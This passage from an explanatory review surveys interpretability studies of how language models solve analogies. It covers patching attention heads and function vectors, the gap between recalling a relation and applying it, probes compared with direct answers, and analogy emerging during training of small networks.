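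Wessel then recorded the activity of these heads on prompts with ten complete lines and copied it into prompts with fewer. With one complete line, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 percent. With no complete lines, the prompt contained only two tokens and their separators, so nothing in it indicated a rule. Copying the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads still raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 56 percent. Copying activity from ABB prompts instead raised the model's accuracy at repeating the second token from 8 to 73 percent.

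The copied activity was partly independent of the tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the activity of symbolic induction heads worked equally well when the recorded prompt shared no tokens with the new one. In the other two models, the benefit was roughly a third to a half smaller without shared tokens.

Function vectors gave a similar result. In Gemma 2 2B, adding one vector to a prompt with no examples raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 percent. When Wessel also removed the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13 percent, so the vector could indicate the rule, but the model needed those heads to turn the rule into a token.

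Wessel concludes that the examples supply input to a computation already in the parameters and don't specify a new one. On this reading, a model that solves the "ks ixe" problem retrieves a stored rule and applies it to new material, which is closer to degree 2 than to degree 5. The result still rules out simple association, because the tokens are random and the answer changes with the examples. It doesn't show what happens when a rule joins several steps, and Wessel notes that a three-column pattern with copying is very simple. The pattern of growing effects also held for letter strings, but those rules are familiar too.

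### Finding a relation without using it

A model can also fail on a relation it has stored. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for the point where this happens. They tested Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

They first removed problems where a success or failure would be hard to interpret. If a model couldn't complete "The author of *1984* is", it lacked the fact. If it answered "George Orwell" after "*1984* is to" alone, or when the prompt left out Jane Austen, it didn't need the first pair. From the remaining problems, they took 500 that each model had solved and 500 that it had failed, chosen separately for each model.

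To locate the useful information, researchers stopped the last position in the prompt from taking in information from one word at a time. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, while blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers changed many answers. The vector for the second word, "Jane Austen", therefore seems to hold most of what the model takes from the first pair.

They then checked what those vectors contained by inserting them into a new prompt, whose examples, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", lead the model to name a relation. The vectors contained facts about the individual words whether the model had solved the analogy or not, but they contained the relation much more often when it had.

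A missing relation did not explain all the failures, so Lee and colleagues tried two repairs. They replaced the first word pair with a pair from a problem that the model had solved and that used the same relation. If the model was still wrong, they copied the vector for the second word into the position of "as", which links the two halves of the problem. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each repair corrected.

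| Model | New first pair | Patching, for the answers still wrong | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38.4 | 38.1 | 61.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 25.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.6 | 30.5 | 55.3 |

Using a better first pair corrected about 38 of every 100 wrong answers by Gemma, patching corrected another 24, and 38 stayed wrong. Lee and colleagues infer that models often find the relation but don't pass it on to the second half of the problem. They contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation but apply it fairly easily once they have it.

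The difference between the repairs is less clear than this suggests. A new first pair may help because it is a more typical example of the relation, and the patching figures come from the best-performing combination of layers, so they show the benefit at its largest. The repairs also covered only authors, composers and official languages. But the models had already recalled the facts correctly, so gaps in memory can't explain the failures. Even when these older models only had to retrieve a relation, they could find it and then fail to use it.

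### Reading more from the activity than from the answers

With longer analogies, too, a model's activity may contain a match that its answer doesn't reflect. Researchers often test for this with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some property from the model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

Lee and colleagues trained probes to tell an analogous story from one that only shares many nouns with the original. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5 14B, the probes averaged 82.9 percent accuracy. But a probe could do well just by detecting shared nouns, because only the wrong story had many of them.

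The results of a second measure are harder to explain this way. Lee and colleagues compared the tokens in two stories and counted the pairs in which each token was the other's closest match. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the models answered correctly, the original story had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the misleading one, even though the misleading story shared nouns with the original. When the models were wrong, the misleading story usually had more.

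*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes directly with models' answers. In one task, a model ranked stories by how well they matched another story's underlying message. One pair was a story about a business owner who compares past hardship to gold in a furnace and a story about a village presenter who grows stronger through setbacks. In the other task, the model ranked phrases from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely they paralleled a given phrase, as "strength might be weakened" parallels "health might be wounded". The score is 1 when every true match ranks at the top.

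| Method | Stories | Sermon phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small Llama 3 model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Small Llama 3 models, asked directly | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |

On the sermons, the probe did far better than the Llama models did when they answered directly. But parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The vectors may therefore have given the probe more information about a phrase's position in the text than about its structure. The models that answered directly saw the phrases in random order, so they couldn't use distance as a cue.

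On the stories, which are closer to analogy, probing the models revealed no more than their answers did. The Llama models scored a matching story above a non-matching one only about half the time, no better than guessing. This gives little support to the idea that small models recognise analogies between stories and fail only to report them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher, so results from models with up to 8 billion parameters can be a poor guide to the strongest systems.

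### Watching analogy appear during training

Most of the studies above examine already trained models, whose training text is too large to control. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks on invented facts to see when the ability to solve analogies appeared (*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*). Their standard network had one layer and one attention head.

A simple version of their task has two groups of three people with matching relations:

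- Ana teaches Ben, and Ben feeds Cleo.
- Dov teaches Eli, and Eli feeds Fay.

The training facts include links like these and some of the matches between the groups, such as "Ana's counterpart is Dov". The researchers then test the network on two kinds of statement they left out of training. Composition joins two links, as in "the person whom Ana's pupil feeds is Cleo". Analogy requires the network to infer a missing match, such as "Ben's counterpart is Eli", using only Ben's and Eli's places in their groups.

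The networks first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose them, and only later could solve analogies by supplying missing counterparts. Analogy was less robust than composition. It took much longer to appear with more entities, and it never appeared when there were too few kinds of relation to tell the entities apart or when Minegishi and colleagues withheld 90 percent of the matches from training. Larger networks were steadily better at composition but not at analogy, although changing the learning rate restored the deeper networks' performance.

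The networks solved analogies by lining up their vectors for the two groups, so that nearly the same step led from each entity to its counterpart. Early in training, the groups had no matching arrangement. Minegishi and colleagues measured the alignment with *Dirichlet energy*, which here is the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. If Ben is at (1, 2) and Eli at (4, 6), the pair contributes 3² + 4² = 25. If training moves Eli to (2, 2), it contributes 1. The energy fell before the network began to answer correctly.

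The network then added the vector for "counterpart" to the vector for Ben and reached a point near Eli:

Eli ≈ Ben + counterpart

The parallelogram rule works here too, but only after the network has arranged its vectors to fit it. The arrangement came from the pattern of links, which supports the idea that a network can learn roles from relations alone.

In the standard test, each network had to find only one missing counterpart, because each group had ten entities and a tenth of the matches were held back, though Minegishi and colleagues averaged results over three networks and also tried larger sets. The networks also received a special "counterpart" token, which everyday analogies lack. Analogical reasoning could still emerge without it, but with more difficulty.

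To test whether larger models do something similar, Minegishi and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters a prompt that described two matching groups and asked for a missing counterpart. The energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models behaved similarly, as did models given analogies in ordinary language. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational, since they did not change the arrangement and check whether the answers changed. The parallelogram rule may also describe these artificial groups better than it describes word analogies. Liu and colleagues found the rule less useful for those inside open models than in simple word embeddings.

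### Analogies that training completes by itself

Training can also make a model extend a fact about one thing to a similar thing. Suppose a model learns that mivos and fenks both have scales, and that mivos lay eggs. It may then answer that fenks lay eggs, although no training text linked fenks to eggs. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved in *Feature Resemblance* that this happens in a simplified network. Learning the shared property gives the two animals nearly the same internal vector, so whatever the network then learns about one applies to the other.

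The network transfers the fact about eggs to fenks if it learns about the scales first, but if it learns about mivos' eggs before it learns that fenks resemble mivos, it can fit every training fact and still fail on fenks. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory. This kind of analogy depends more on shared attributes than on relations between pairs, so it is closer to Gentner's literal similarity than to the comparison of an atom with the solar system.

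It also makes the second condition for evidence of construction harder to meet. A model may have stored a link between fenks and eggs during training even if the link appears nowhere in its training text. A search of the text would then find nothing, although the model would be answering from memory.

### When the model writes out its steps

Nearly all of these experiments examine answers that a model gives without intermediate steps, but many current systems write out their reasoning first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tested both ways of answering in models that take pictures as well as text. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, a few heads carried most of the effect of a relation on the answer. When the researchers removed the three strongest heads from Gemma 4 26B, its direct answers were no better than guessing. When the model wrote out its reasoning, still without those heads,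 it was right 100 percent of the time.

Written reasoning therefore let the model reach the answer without those three heads. An account of the heads behind a direct answer may leave out much of what a reasoning model does. Written reasoning may compensate for the missing heads less reliably on harder problems. Removing the same three heads also lowered the share of grid cells that the model got right on ARC-AGI-1, more than removing three random heads did.
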